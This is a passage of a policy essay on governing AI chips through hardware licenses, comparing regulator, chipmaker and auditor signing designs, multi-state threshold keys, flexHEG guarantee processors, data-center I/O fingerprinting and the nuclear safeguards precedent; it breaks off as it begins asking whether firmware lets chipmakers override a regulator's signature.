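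### One agency with all the powers

An agency has the legal power to demand records, impose fines and refer cases to prosecutors, which a chipmaker lacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, already combines most of the jobs for export licenses. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China with case-by-case review. The bureau wrote the conditions, decides each application together with other agencies, and may check what applicants certify "using any methods it deems appropriate". The change took effect on January 15, 2026, the day it was published, because export control law exempts such rules from advance notice and public comment.

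A single agency is also easier to hold responsible. If a forbidden chip runs or a hospital's chips stop, Congress and the courts know whom to question. If the jobs are divided, the chipmaker can say it followed the policy, and the regulator can say the auditor approved the chip. O'Gara and colleagues add that government bodies are more likely than companies to pursue safety without commercial incentives getting in the way.

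The agency would have to learn much of the work from scratch. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers to report how much computing power they used. None had an independent technical way to verify the figures. Staff and training could fix that in time.

The more serious objection is that a single agency could favor or punish individual firms. The H200 decisions give some idea of how favoritism might arise. The government takes a 25 percent cut of Nvidia's H200 sales to China, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. At the price of about $27,000 given in Reuters' *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions*, that is roughly $6,750 per chip. The money goes to the government rather than the bureau's officials, but the arrangement weakens the claim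 that public bodies are free of commercial incentives.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people with knowledge of the matter who said the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressured staff to speed up approvals. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*, which summarizes New York Times reporting, describes a buyer called New Matrix that passed the bureau's review although reporters found no activity at its listed address. Its owners had ties to a private equity firm under American restrictions. Neither account proves favoritism, but if both are accurate, a few officials could hurry or approve a sale without agreement from anyone outside government.

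The greater worry with operating licenses is that the agency could use them to punish companies, because they must be renewed every month or so for as long as the chip works. A company that criticized the agency would need its signature again within about a month. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that licenses for specific devices would give a government substantially more power over individual users, which it could abuse.

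### Rules for everyone, licenses for one

That report is the third in a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), which would put a supervising processor beside each AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes two ways of controlling a chip. A rule is a condition that the chip itself checks, such as a cap on the computation used to train any one model. A license is a permission that an authority grants or refuses.

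A rule would generally be the same for everyone, so whoever sets it can't easily use it against one company. A regulator that wanted to hurt one AI developer with a computation limit would have to impose the same limit on all the others, including the ones it favors, and they would object. Licenses don't offer this protection, because the regulator can refuse to sign one customer's license while signing another's.

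Rules alone aren't enough, because a chip can count its own operations but can't detect that its owner lied to an inspector or that somebody stole it. Petrie and colleagues want licenses for cases like these, where the authority acts on facts that the chip can't observe. Their example is a developer who must pass an audit before a very large training run.

The distinction is also weaker than it looks, because a rule written in general terms can still be aimed at one target. *International Security Applications* gives the example of a rule that slows one type of chip or AI model used mainly by one country. Within a country, a rule for "data centers above 9,000 chips in the northern district" amounts to refusing a license if only one data center fits that description. Petrie and colleagues concede that whoever sets the rules can have great power over how people use the chips, with few resources.

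Location checks fall somewhere between the two. If a chip locks itself unless a nearby landmark server answers it, the server's owner controls where chips can run. The owner can also shut down a particular chip by ignoring its requests if those requests identify it. Petrie and colleagues suggest anonymous requests, which would prevent the owner from telling one customer's chips from another's in the same place, but a determined authority could refuse to answer any chip that didn't identify itself.

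They also suggest limiting the effect of refusing a license. A chip without a license could fall back on a "baseline ruleset" that always permits some computing, such as work on small clusters or with models that an authority has already approved as safe. They compare this to a bill of rights. A hospital could keep running an approved diagnostic model even if a vindictive regulator refused it a license or a server crashed. But nobody could reliably force owners to update the baseline, so a loophole might stay open for the life of the chip.

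Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) write in *Resourced Authority* that whoever holds the license signing key that the hardware trusts "is the governance authority". Their subject is public control over deployed AI agents rather than chip exports, but the point applies to both. They name a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of stakeholder representatives as possible holders, and treat the choice as a basic assumption of any such system. If a regulator signs the rules but somebody else controls the license key, the regulator has authority only if something ensures that the key is used according to those rules.

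### Three ways to split the work

None of these proposals fully divides the work among a regulator, a chipmaker and an auditor, so the three designs below combine parts of them. In each design, the regulator writes and signs the policy. The chipmaker vouches for the hardware and runs the servers that take requests. The auditor runs the verifier and the landmark servers. The designs differ in whose signature the chip waits for. All three assume that the chipmaker doesn't use a firmware update to remove the license check.

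The regulator could sign every license. The data center sends its chips' nonces to the chipmaker's server, which attaches the auditor's result and passes the request to the regulator. The regulator signs, and the server returns the license. Petrie assumes a thousand security blocks per chip, each with its own nonce. At that number, one renewal for 10,000 chips takes ten million signatures, so a machine has to sign, while officials decide which customers it serves.

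For a million chips in data centers of 10,000, the regulator would have to decide 100 renewals a month, or 1,200 a year. If each took an official two working days, the regulator would need about 11 people for renewals alone, slightly more than the ten employees the Congressional Budget Office expected the entire Chip Security Act to require. By comparison, the bureau expected its H200 rule to bring in about 100 additional applications a year. Under this design the regulator can enable any chip by itself, so it has most of the single agency's power, but it depends on someone else's evidence.

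Or the regulator could sign only the policy, and the chipmaker could issue licenses under it. Most renewals would then involve no official. If one in twenty raised a problem, the regulator would review 60 cases a year instead of 1,200. The chipmaker already runs servers for its customers around the clock, so delays would be short.

The weakness is that the chipmaker holds the license key, which makes it the governing authority as Chandra and colleagues use the term. The usual remedy is to lock the key inside a sealed signing device called a hardware security module. The module would check the regulator's signature on the policy and the auditor's signature on the result, and would reject any request that failed either check. But someone has to install and maintain the module, and a chipmaker that can reprogram it alone can ignore the policy. Changes to the module should therefore need the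 regulator's approval as well.

The regulator would also want proof that the chipmaker had issued no secret licenses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second flexHEG report, notes that simply showing a signature proves it exists, but proving that none exists probably takes hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the key. The module that holds the key could number its signatures with a counter that can't run backwards. If the counter stands at 5,000 and the log has 4,990 entries, ten licenses are missing. A copy of the key in a second, undeclared module would defeat this method, which is why the evidence has to cover every device.

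Alternatively, the chip could require two signatures, one from the regulator and one from the chipmaker. Petrie's chip lock could do this without a new circuit. The designer would wire the regulator's public key into half the security blocks and the chipmaker's into the other half. With only one party's licenses, half the blocks would stop and the chip would be useless. A thief who stole one key couldn't license a chip, and a regulator who wanted to license one as a favor to a friend would need the chipmaker's cooperation.

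When two signatures are required, nothing runs until the slower party signs. The H200 trade is a rough example because it needs the consent of two governments. Washington allowed the trade in January 2026, when Chinese companies had already ordered more than two million chips. On July 14, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that limited numbers were arriving under China's own permits. The need for two approvals may not have been the only cause of the delay, but either government could have held up the trade alone.

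| | Regulator signs every license | Chipmaker issues under a signed policy | Chip demands both signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enable a forbidden chip with a key alone | Regulator | Chipmaker, if it controls the signing module | Nobody |
| Who can disable a lawful chip alone | Regulator, chipmaker or auditor | Regulator, chipmaker or auditor | Regulator, chipmaker or auditor |
| Who can deceive the others alone | Auditor, or chipmaker through false reference values | The same | The same |
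| Delay | Regulator's review at each renewal | Short, except for problem cases | As long as the slower signer takes |
| Regulator's staff | Largest, with a signing service to run | Smallest | As large as if it signed alone |

The second and third rows are the same for all three designs, so no design protects a lawful customer whom one party wants to shut down. A lock that accepted either signature would help that customer, because the chips would stop only if both parties refused to sign. *International Security Applications* suggests this for governments, so that a license from any one of several states would be enough. But a lock shared this way by a regulator and a chipmaker would let the chipmaker license whatever it liked. Protection against punishment has to come mainly from general rules, a baseline of permitted computing and a right of appeal.

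The signed-policy design looks best for ordinary domestic and export use, provided the chipmaker alone can't reprogram the signing module. It is the cheapest of the three designs and the only one in which a regulator of realistic size could keep up. Requiring two signatures is worth the delay when the worst outcome is that a forbidden chip runs, as in sales to a little-trusted buyer.

### A 30-day renewal for 10,000 chips

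Consider a data center with 10,000 chips under the signed-policy design. Its current licenses have seven days left, and the operator wants another 30. The regulator's policy, which is invented for this example, has four terms:

- A license lasts 30 days at full use.
- A chip qualifies if it has answered the auditor from its approved site within the past week and runs approved firmware.
- A chip that hasn't answered gets no license.
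- If more than 20 chips in 10,000 fail to answer, the rest get licenses for only ten days at a time until the operator accounts for the missing ones.

| Message | From and to | Who signs it | What the recipient checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Regulator to chipmaker and auditor | Regulator, with its policy key | Signature, version and expiry date |
| Evidence: identity, firmware measurements and nonces | Each chip to auditor, in reply to a timed challenge | The chip, with its own key | Chipmaker's certificate, reference values and reply time |
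| Result: which chips passed | Auditor to operator, with a copy to the regulator | Auditor | Signature and date |
| Renewal request: the result and the signed nonces | Operator to chipmaker | Operator | That each nonce comes from a chip on the list |
| Licenses | Chipmaker's signing module to operator, who passes them to the chips | The module, with the license key | The chip checks the signature and the nonce |
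| Log of licenses issued | Signing module to regulator and auditor | The module | That the entries match the counter |

If all goes well, machines do everything listed after the policy in the table, and the renewal could take minutes. The request is about 100 megabytes, at roughly ten kilobytes of nonces per chip. Each chip has to sign its own nonces, because otherwise the operator could submit nonces from a chip that had left the building as if they came from one still there.

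Now suppose the auditor reports that 40 chips didn't respond. The signing module issues no licenses for those 40, and because 40 exceeds the limit of 20, it gives the other 9,960 chips licenses for ten days instead of 30. The auditor's copy of the result goes directly to the regulator, so the operator can't hide it by abandoning its request. Nobody has accused the operator of anything yet, since chips can also fail to respond because they broke, a technician unplugged them or the network failed.

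The operator then has ten days to find them. Suppose it finds 31 in a storeroom, plugs them in and has them respond to the auditor's server. The chipmaker confirms with signed receipts that another six went back to it for repair. The 31 get licenses, the data center returns to 30-day renewals, and the regulator opens an investigation into the three still missing, which stay on a list of chips that the module will not license.

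If somebody did steal those three, they would not work for long. Petrie's design counts operations, not days, so running a chip slowly makes the license last longer but gets no more work out of it. Even a chip that disappears just after a renewal has only 30 days of full use left. The price of an H200 comes to about 60 cents an hour over the five-year life that Petrie assumes, but about $37.50 an hour over 30 days, or sixty times as much. That makes diversion a very poor bargain for someone who has to buy the chips first, as long as nobody breaks the lock and nobody else can issue a license.

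The term about the remaining 9,960 chips is the hardest to write. If they kept their full 30 days whatever happened, an operator could let a few dozen chips go missing every month without consequence. If they all stopped, one faulty network switch could shut down a data center. If the policy didn't cover the case, the chipmaker would have to decide for itself, which would give it the discretion over individual customers that the signed policy was meant to remove.

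The auditor could also falsely report, by mistake or out of malice, that all 10,000 chips were missing, which would stop every license under this policy. Chandra and colleagues treat a finding of harm as a claim that others can challenge within a set period, with an appeal to a slower and more trusted process. They also want a halt to be a pause for review with due process, rather than an instant kill switch. For chips, this could mean a short license extension while a second auditor repeats the test. The policy would need to limit these extensions, because otherwise anyone with stolen chips would request one.

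### The auditor

The January 2026 rule offers a partial model for the auditor. Before any shipment of H200s leaves the United States for China, an outside laboratory must confirm that the chips match the description in the exporter's application. It checks that they fall below limits on total processing performance (a measure of computing power) and memory bandwidth, and confirms other specifications, such as memory capacity and how fast the chips can exchange data with one another. The chips already pass through the United States because the government collects its 25 percent, like a tariff, when they arrive from Taiwan.

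According to the bureau's explanation of the rule, the laboratory must have its headquarters and do its testing in the United States. No company from China or another country under an American arms embargo may control it. It can't have a financial interest in any party to the transaction, and it needs the expertise to check the specifications. It doesn't have to test every chip, but it chooses the sample itself so that an exporter can't hand-pick the chips to be tested.

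Sampling suits this job because chips of the same model should all perform alike, but it would be a poor way to find missing chips. If 40 of 10,000 were missing, an auditor who checked 100 at random would have about a one in three chance of noticing, and would need to check around 720 to have a 95 percent chance. An auditor of operating licenses should therefore demand a signed reply from every chip, which costs little once the servers exist.

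The test also covers less than its announcement suggested. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that testing would verify the product's "performance and security", but its explanation of the rule mentions only technical capabilities and functions. The laboratory examines the chip and does not check the customer, so it would have found no problem with an H200 going to New Matrix. Saif Khan, a former White House technology official, told Reuters that the administration would struggle to enforce the requirement that Chinese cloud companies screen their own customers. The laboratories probably had little practice by July, because so few chips had been exported.

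An auditor of chip licenses would need stricter terms in several respects. Accreditation, meaning formal approval of an auditor's competence and independence, should cover the auditor's ties to the regulator as well as to the companies. The auditor reads the signing module's log, which could show that the regulator had used its policy to favor somebody. An auditor whose approval the regulator could cancel at will would be reluctant to report this. NIST might be a natural accreditor, since CNAS wanted it to lead the development of on-chip controls and write technical standards for them, but NIST and the export control bureau both belong to the Commerce Department. It would be safer to have a body outside Commerce accredit auditors and to let the regulator suspend an auditor only for stated reasons.

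Payment raises the same difficulty. If data centers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who finds missing chips may lose a client. If the regulator pays from its own budget, the auditor has a reason to be lenient with the regulator. A levy on each chip sold, held in a separate fund, would avoid both problems if the accreditor assigned auditors at random and paid them fixed fees. Enough money is available, since the government's share of a single order of 10,000 H200s would be about $67.5 million, more than five times the highest estimate of the yearly cost of a worldwide network of landmark servers.

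The auditor also needs evidence that hasn't passed through the people it is checking. Under the H200 rule, the exporter reports the laboratory's results to the bureau. In the renewal above, the chips send their responses straight to the auditor, which writes directly to the regulator. The auditor would still depend on the chipmaker for a complete list of chips sold, because it can't tell that a chip is missing if the chip was never listed. It could test the list by comparing it with the fabricator's production records and visiting data centers without warning.

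Companies will reasonably want limits on what an auditor can see. Identity, location and firmware are enough for the renewal above, and none of them reveals what a customer is computing. Petrie and colleagues note that a chip can deliberately delay its reply, so that the timing confirms the chip is in the approved region without revealing its location more exactly. For checks that require detailed records of a company's work, they suggest letting the auditor's representative read the records in a controlled room and leave with only what they remember.

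Even with full access, an auditor can certify only some facts about the chips and their use. Chandra and colleagues point out that hardware can show which model ran and how much computing it used, but not whether the result was harmful. The auditor can report that 40 chips are missing or that a data center runs unapproved firmware, but the regulator decides whether a customer has misused its chips, and a court can review that decision.

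## Several states share the signing key

A company that loses its operating licenses can appeal to the courts of its own country, but a foreign government can't count on those courts. If the Commerce Department held the license key for chips in Chinese data centers, Beijing would have to assume that Washington might stop signing licenses during a trade dispute or a war. Washington would have the same worry about a key in Beijing. Each would also doubt the other's verifier, because a government that checks its own side's chips can pass all of them, whether or not they comply.

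Several states can divide the authority among themselves by holding the signing key together, so that no single state can use it. The alternative is a neutral third party that inspects both sides and reports only whether they comply, but Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find or create a body that all the major powers would trust with that authority.

### The flexHEG design

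The flexHEG reports contain the most detailed plan for this. Inside each AI chip's enclosure, a supervising processor called the guarantee processor would handle all data entering or leaving the chip. It could read, block or encrypt the data, and sign statements about it. For example, it could count the arithmetic operations used to produce a model, add the counts that arrive with data from other guarantee processors, and sign a statement that the total was below an agreed limit. The statement would not reveal the exact total or anything else about the model.

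The enclosure protects both chips from physical interference. If its sensors detect an attempt to open it, the enclosure erases the secret keys, including the one that signs the statements. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep the circuits that do this separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a simpler enclosure that just shows signs of tampering would be enough for an agreement that only verifies past behavior. The self-destructing kind is for chips that must keep obeying rules even if their owner openly turns against the agreement.

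The plans and code would be public, so that every state's engineers could search them for backdoors. Publication helps, but it doesn't prove that there are no backdoors. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites suspicions that the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, deliberately weakened DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, two encryption standards that anyone could read. It therefore suggests that engineers from rival states design the most sensitive parts together and justify each choice to one another.

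The guarantee processor's firmware can also contain a ruleset, a signed policy that the chip enforces on itself. Whoever assembles the device loads the public keys of the parties entitled to change the ruleset. Those parties could be the chip's owner alone, who might want to prove something to customers, or a quorum of states.

The plan has become more modest over time. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wanted a quorum to sign every firmware update. They also described work on a proof of concept that would cost under $5,000 a unit but would not meet all their security requirements. A memo from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), predicted that a concentrated effort could demonstrate convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2025, *Technical Options* still proposed a research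 program of $10 million to $100 million, with deployment two to four years away if the parts fitted easily into existing hardware.

By then Petrie and colleagues had also given up part of the original idea. David Dalrymple, a member of the group who came up with it, had imagined chips that enforced an international ruleset by themselves and reported nothing to anyone. The group concluded that early versions probably couldn't do this, partly because nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to check them. They now treat a quorum-controlled ruleset as one option and a chip that only verifies claims as another.

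### How several holders make one signature

There are two ways to make a chip require approval from a quorum of states. The simpler is to store a public key for each state on the chip and have it count signatures. *Technical Options* gives short code for this. The chip hashes the proposed update, then checks each attached signature against the signer's public key, skipping signers who aren't on its list or have already been counted. It accepts the update once it has *k* valid signatures. Different updates can have different thresholds, such as a supermajority for a new ruleset and a smaller majority for changing one number within an agreed range.

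With a threshold signature, at least *k* of the *n* key holders must work together to produce one ordinary signature. The chip checks that signature against a single public key, so it doesn't have to count approvals itself. This relies on secret sharing, a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Two points determine a straight line. Suppose the signing key is 7, and someone hides it as the height of the line *y* = 7 + 4*x* at *x* = 0. Three holders receive the heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two of them can recover the key. The holders of 11 and 15, for instance, compute 2 × 11 − 15 = 7. A single holder learns nothing about the key, because a line through one point could have any height at *x* = 0. Replacing the line with a parabola, which takes three points to determine, raises the threshold to three holders. Real systems use the same method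 with very large numbers and modular arithmetic.

If the holders put the key back together to sign something, whoever did the calculation could keep a copy. They therefore need to sign without ever assembling it. The arithmetic is easiest to follow with Schnorr signatures, a close relative of ECDSA that also has a signing key *d* and a public key *Q* = *dG*. A single signer picks a random number *u*, computes *R* = *uG*, and hashes *R*, *Q* and the message together to get a number *e*. The signature is *R* and *s* = *u* + *ed*, and the chip checks that *sG* = *R* + *eQ*. Three of five holders can produce the same thing like this:

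1. During setup, each of the five holders picks a random parabola and sends every other holder one point on it. Each holder adds up the values for its own position, and the total is its share, *d*ᵢ. The five shares lie on a new parabola whose height at zero is *d*, a number that nobody has computed. The holders can still work out *Q* and publish it.
2. When three holders agree to sign a message, each picks its own random *u*ᵢ and announces *R*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ*G*. They add these to get *R*, and hash to get *e*.
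3. Each of the three computes *s*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ + *ew*ᵢ*d*ᵢ. The weight *w*ᵢ depends only on which three are signing. (In the example with the line, the weights were 2 and −1.)
4. Anyone can add the three results. The weighted shares sum to *d*, so the total is *u* + *ed*, which is an ordinary signature.

A real protocol adds safeguards, such as making the holders commit to their *R*ᵢ before they see anyone else's. ECDSA takes more rounds of messages because its formula divides by the random number, but the result is still a normal ECDSA signature. Petrie's chip lock could therefore accept signatures from a 3-of-5 key without changes to its circuits.

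Separate signatures show which states approved an update. A threshold signature of this kind looks the same whichever three holders made it, so a state could help to sign something and later deny it. But holders of a threshold key can replace their shares, and even admit a new member, without changing the public key in the chips. The old shares still work together, so three former members who kept theirs could go on signing. Separate signatures would usually suit a treaty better, because governments will want to know who approved what. Threshold signatures suit very small circuits and chips whose public key nobody can change.

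### The arithmetic for five holders

Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of compromise, meaning that somebody steals its share or takes control of it, and a separate 5% chance of being unavailable when a signature is due. For now, assume that what happens to one holder doesn't affect the others.

With a single key and a single holder, the chance of misuse is 5% and the chance of a stall is 5%. With a 3-of-5 key, misuse requires at least three compromised holders. The probability is

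10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

or about 0.12%. The key stalls only if at least three holders are unavailable, which has the same probability. The last column of the table adds a 1% chance that somebody coerces all the holders at once.

| Signatures needed | Misuse | Stall | Misuse with a 1% chance of joint coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key, one holder | 5% | 5% | 6% |
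| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% | 23.4% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 3.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% | 1.0% |

Requiring all five signatures reduces the chance of misuse to about one in three million, but the system then stalls more than a fifth of the time. With a 3-of-5 key, misuse and stalling are each over forty times less likely than with a single key.

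Most of the protection against misuse disappears once the holders can fail together. With the 1% chance of joint coercion, a 3-of-5 key is only about five times safer than a single key. A 5-of-9 key would reduce the independent risk to about 0.003%, but the total would still be about 1%. After the first few holders, adding one that the same government can't pressure helps much more than adding another that it can.

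### Counting blocs

States also vote together by choice. Suppose the largest bloc of allies has *b* of the *n* seats, and a signature needs *k* of them. To prevent the bloc from signing alone, *k* must be at least *b* + 1. To prevent it from blocking everyone else, the other *n* − *b* seats must be enough to sign, so *k* can be at most *n* − *b*. Both conditions can hold only if *n* is at least 2*b* + 1, which means the largest bloc must have fewer than half the seats.

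Two blocs with equal numbers of seats can't share the key without each being able to sign or veto alone. If each has three of six seats, a threshold of three lets either bloc sign whatever it likes, and a threshold of four lets either veto everything. With a seventh, neutral seat and a threshold of four, neither bloc could sign or veto alone. But the neutral holder would decide every question on which the blocs disagreed, and could help one impose rules on the other. Each bloc would reject any candidate it thought the other could bribe or threaten, so they would still need to find a third party they both trusted.

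*International Security Applications* predicts that the major powers will insist on vetoes for much the same reason. Under majority voting, the others could combine against a leading AI developer, perhaps to make it share its technology. (The report says that *n* − *k* votes are enough to block a rule, but blocking it actually takes one more. In a 3-of-5 vote, two refusals still leave three signers.) Its preferred design has a few approvers, all of whom must sign a new ruleset. Smaller states could share one approver's seat.

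Giving every state a veto makes it hard to use the rules against any one of them, but it also lets the state least worried about a danger decide whether the chips guard against it. Adding states slows agreement and makes it more likely that one of them will not be worried about a given danger.

Two rival blocs are still better off with a mutual veto than with a threshold that either can meet alone, as long as a veto only keeps the existing rules in place. If either bloc could veto the renewal of operating licenses, it could shut down the other's data centers. The same report therefore suggests a lower threshold for extending the current rules than for changing them.

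### What an international body would do

States that share a signing key must still decide who counts the chips and who inspects the factories. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency to develop common safeguards and monitor whether states apply them. A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would bar exports of advanced chips to any state whose domestic regulation the agency had not certified. The agreement would start with a unique identity for each chip and a registry, then add random audits, and only later rely on features built into the chips.

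Belfield thinks the supply chain makes this practical. Many of its steps depend on one to three companies, whereas each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. This concentration would also make the agency's members unequal, because a government that can cut off the supply of new chips has power over the others that no allocation of key shares can balance.

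*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more drastic plan, a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a set amount of computation. Operating licenses would be one of its tools. The paper compares the system to taxation, in which a tax code defines what people owe, employers withhold it from wages, and auditors look for evasion afterwards. It doesn't claim that governments are ready to agree to the plan.

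*International Security Applications* describes an international body that would standardize the design of flexHEG chips, oversee their production, and keep a registry of factories, chips and data centers. Each bloc could keep a representative in every factory. A party other than the manufacturer would test the guarantee processors, and inspectors would examine about one finished device in a thousand in great detail. If a factory slipped 1,000 altered devices past the other checks, there would be a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the sample included at least one of them. The chance is over 99.9% for 10,000 altered devices, but less than 10% for 100. Sampling would therefore probably expose an attempt to equip a large secret data center, but it would probably miss a thief trying to extract a powerful model, who may need only one altered device.

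The body could start work before any of this hardware exists. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras right away, according to Scher and Thiergart's 2024 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They found that most of the methods they surveyed need years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for them. However, governments would have to make a major concession by letting foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings.

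Even a shared key can't hold a state that makes its own chips, because it could gradually leave by producing chips without guarantee processors. Petrie and colleagues use a simple game-theoretic model to estimate when states would stay. The agreement is stable if three conditions hold:

- A state that broke it would have at most a 75% chance of winning the race that followed.
- The participants see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without coordination.
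- They value winning at less than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

In the crudest version of such a model, defeat and catastrophe are both worth nothing. Breaking the agreement would then be worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, times as much as keeping it. A government at all three limits would therefore roughly break even by leaving, and one slightly more confident of victory or slightly less afraid of an accident would have a reason to leave.

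### Checking with each side's own equipment

FlexHEG is meant to be a verifier that both sides trust. Today's chips are a poor basis for one. Ansari describes how a developer could use the protected computing mode of Nvidia's H100 to prove facts about its work to a treaty body, but notes that an attacker may extract secrets by measuring the chip's power use and timing. China would also have to trust an American company's root of trust.

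If the two blocs can't agree on one device, each could install its own. *International Security Applications* describes putting a guarantee processor from each bloc in the same enclosure and passing everything through both. The device would lock if their outputs differed, so neither bloc could use a backdoor in its own processor to let a forbidden computation through. The cost of security might rise from 5% to 10% of the price of the chip. But this is a 2-of-2 arrangement, so either bloc could stop the chip by changing its processor's output. The blocs would also need to trust whatever compares the outputs, which might require several enclosures, one inside another, from different makers.

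*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data center, so that its operator can't secretly send out the results of forbidden work. This requires no changes to the chips. A Secure Gateway Device, containing processors from both sides, would sit on the cables between the data center and the outside world. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because passive optical splitters give each a copy of what the other's equipment sends. A passive splitter divides the light in one fiber between two others, and nobody can reprogram it because it has no software.

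Suppose an American data center is under inspection by China. A packet of data on its way out goes through the following steps:

1. One component rewrites the parts of the packet's header that could hide a message, such as arbitrary connection numbers. It replaces them with random values that the two sides generated together. Each side had committed to a number before seeing the other's, and the combination of the two gives a result that neither could choose.
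2. The component then releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them can't carry a code.
3. China's processor hashes the contents and sends only the hash to the Chinese inspectors. The American operator gets a copy through a splitter and checks that nothing else went with it.
4. An American component controls when the hashes leave, in case China's processor tries to leak secrets through their timing. China watches that component's output through another splitter.

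The operator keeps the original data. The inspectors can later pick a hash and demand that the operator send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks whether it gives the same result. The inspectors never see the data. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random challenges would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one.

Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated the device in software. The simulation processed about 39 megabits per second. By their deliberately pessimistic estimate, a data center with 100,000 chips would send out about 40 gigabytes per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Commercial network hardware already handles comparable speeds, so capacity may not be the main difficulty. They estimate that storing a year of the operator's data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. They say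 the design still needs testing on real equipment.

Their estimates also show a large gap. Repeating a language model's computation may not reproduce the original output exactly, because of randomness and small rounding differences. An operator could use these differences to hide about 0.1 bits of secret data in each word fragment the model produces. At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 fragments per second each could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is fully busy and that the operator controls all the output. Making the models' computations exactly repeatable would close most of the gap, and some developers have already done this.

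Both sides also have to believe that the data center has no hidden cable or radio, and to accept the facility that repeats the computations. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting similar taps around that facility, so that nobody would have to trust its computers either. The design makes it hard to get the results of forbidden work out of the data center, but it doesn't prevent the work itself, and a government could still use a model on the premises.

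A sensor on the power supply could partly address that weakness, since each side could attach its own. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the current that an H200 draws during training, ordinary use of a model, and work unrelated to AI. Some recordings contain training hidden within declared ordinary use. Scher and Thiergart expected this kind of workload classification to be difficult if a state tried to deceive the classifier, but easier if inspectors had temporary access to the code.

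### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors use a compromise between a common verifier and two complete sets of equipment. Euratom, Europe's nuclear community under a 1957 treaty, has its own inspectors, who check that civil nuclear material stays in its declared use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which works with the United Nations, checks that states without nuclear weapons don't divert material to make them. An agreement signed in 1973 requires the IAEA to take account of Euratom's work but also to make independent measurements and observations.

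Since 1992 the two have shared much of their equipment, including cameras, seals and measuring instruments, and have tried not to send two inspectors where one would do. But each still draws its own conclusions from the data. For AI chips, one landmark server or one set of cameras would send the same signed data to both blocs, and each would decide what the data shows. This would cost less than duplicating everything, and neither bloc would have to accept the other's conclusions. Both would have to be sure they could trust the shared equipment, which is the purpose of the optical splitters.

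The comparison fails because Euratom and the IAEA are not rivals, and most of the governments behind Euratom also belong to the IAEA. Argentina and Brazil are a closer parallel, because each once suspected the other of wanting a nuclear bomb. Since the early 1990s, their joint agency has sent Brazilian inspectors to Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. However, the two countries had largely made peace before these inspections began.

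The nuclear system also places the fewest obligations on the strongest states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear powers it recognizes accept limited ones voluntarily. But an AI agreement would be of little use unless it bound the United States and China. Nuclear material is also easier to check than computing, because plutonium has to leave its container before anyone can put it in a bomb, while a chip can switch from permitted to forbidden work without moving.

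The most important difference is that nuclear inspectors cannot shut down a plant. If Euratom and the IAEA disagree about one, it keeps running while governments argue about what to do. A chip that needs a joint signature to run would stop if the signature were withheld during such a dispute. The precedent therefore supports sharing measurements between rivals much more than it supports sharing a license key. Two hostile blocs would do better to check each other's chips separately and require joint signatures only for changes to the ruleset, since a refusal would then leave everyone's chips running under the existing rules.

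## Whether a regulator's signature binds the company that writes the firmware

Five states that share a signing key, or a regulator with its own key, depend on every chip to refuse work without a valid signature. If a chip checks its licenses in firmware, the chipmaker can change whether it refuses, because the chipmaker writes the firmware and the chip accepts only updates signed with the chipmaker's key.

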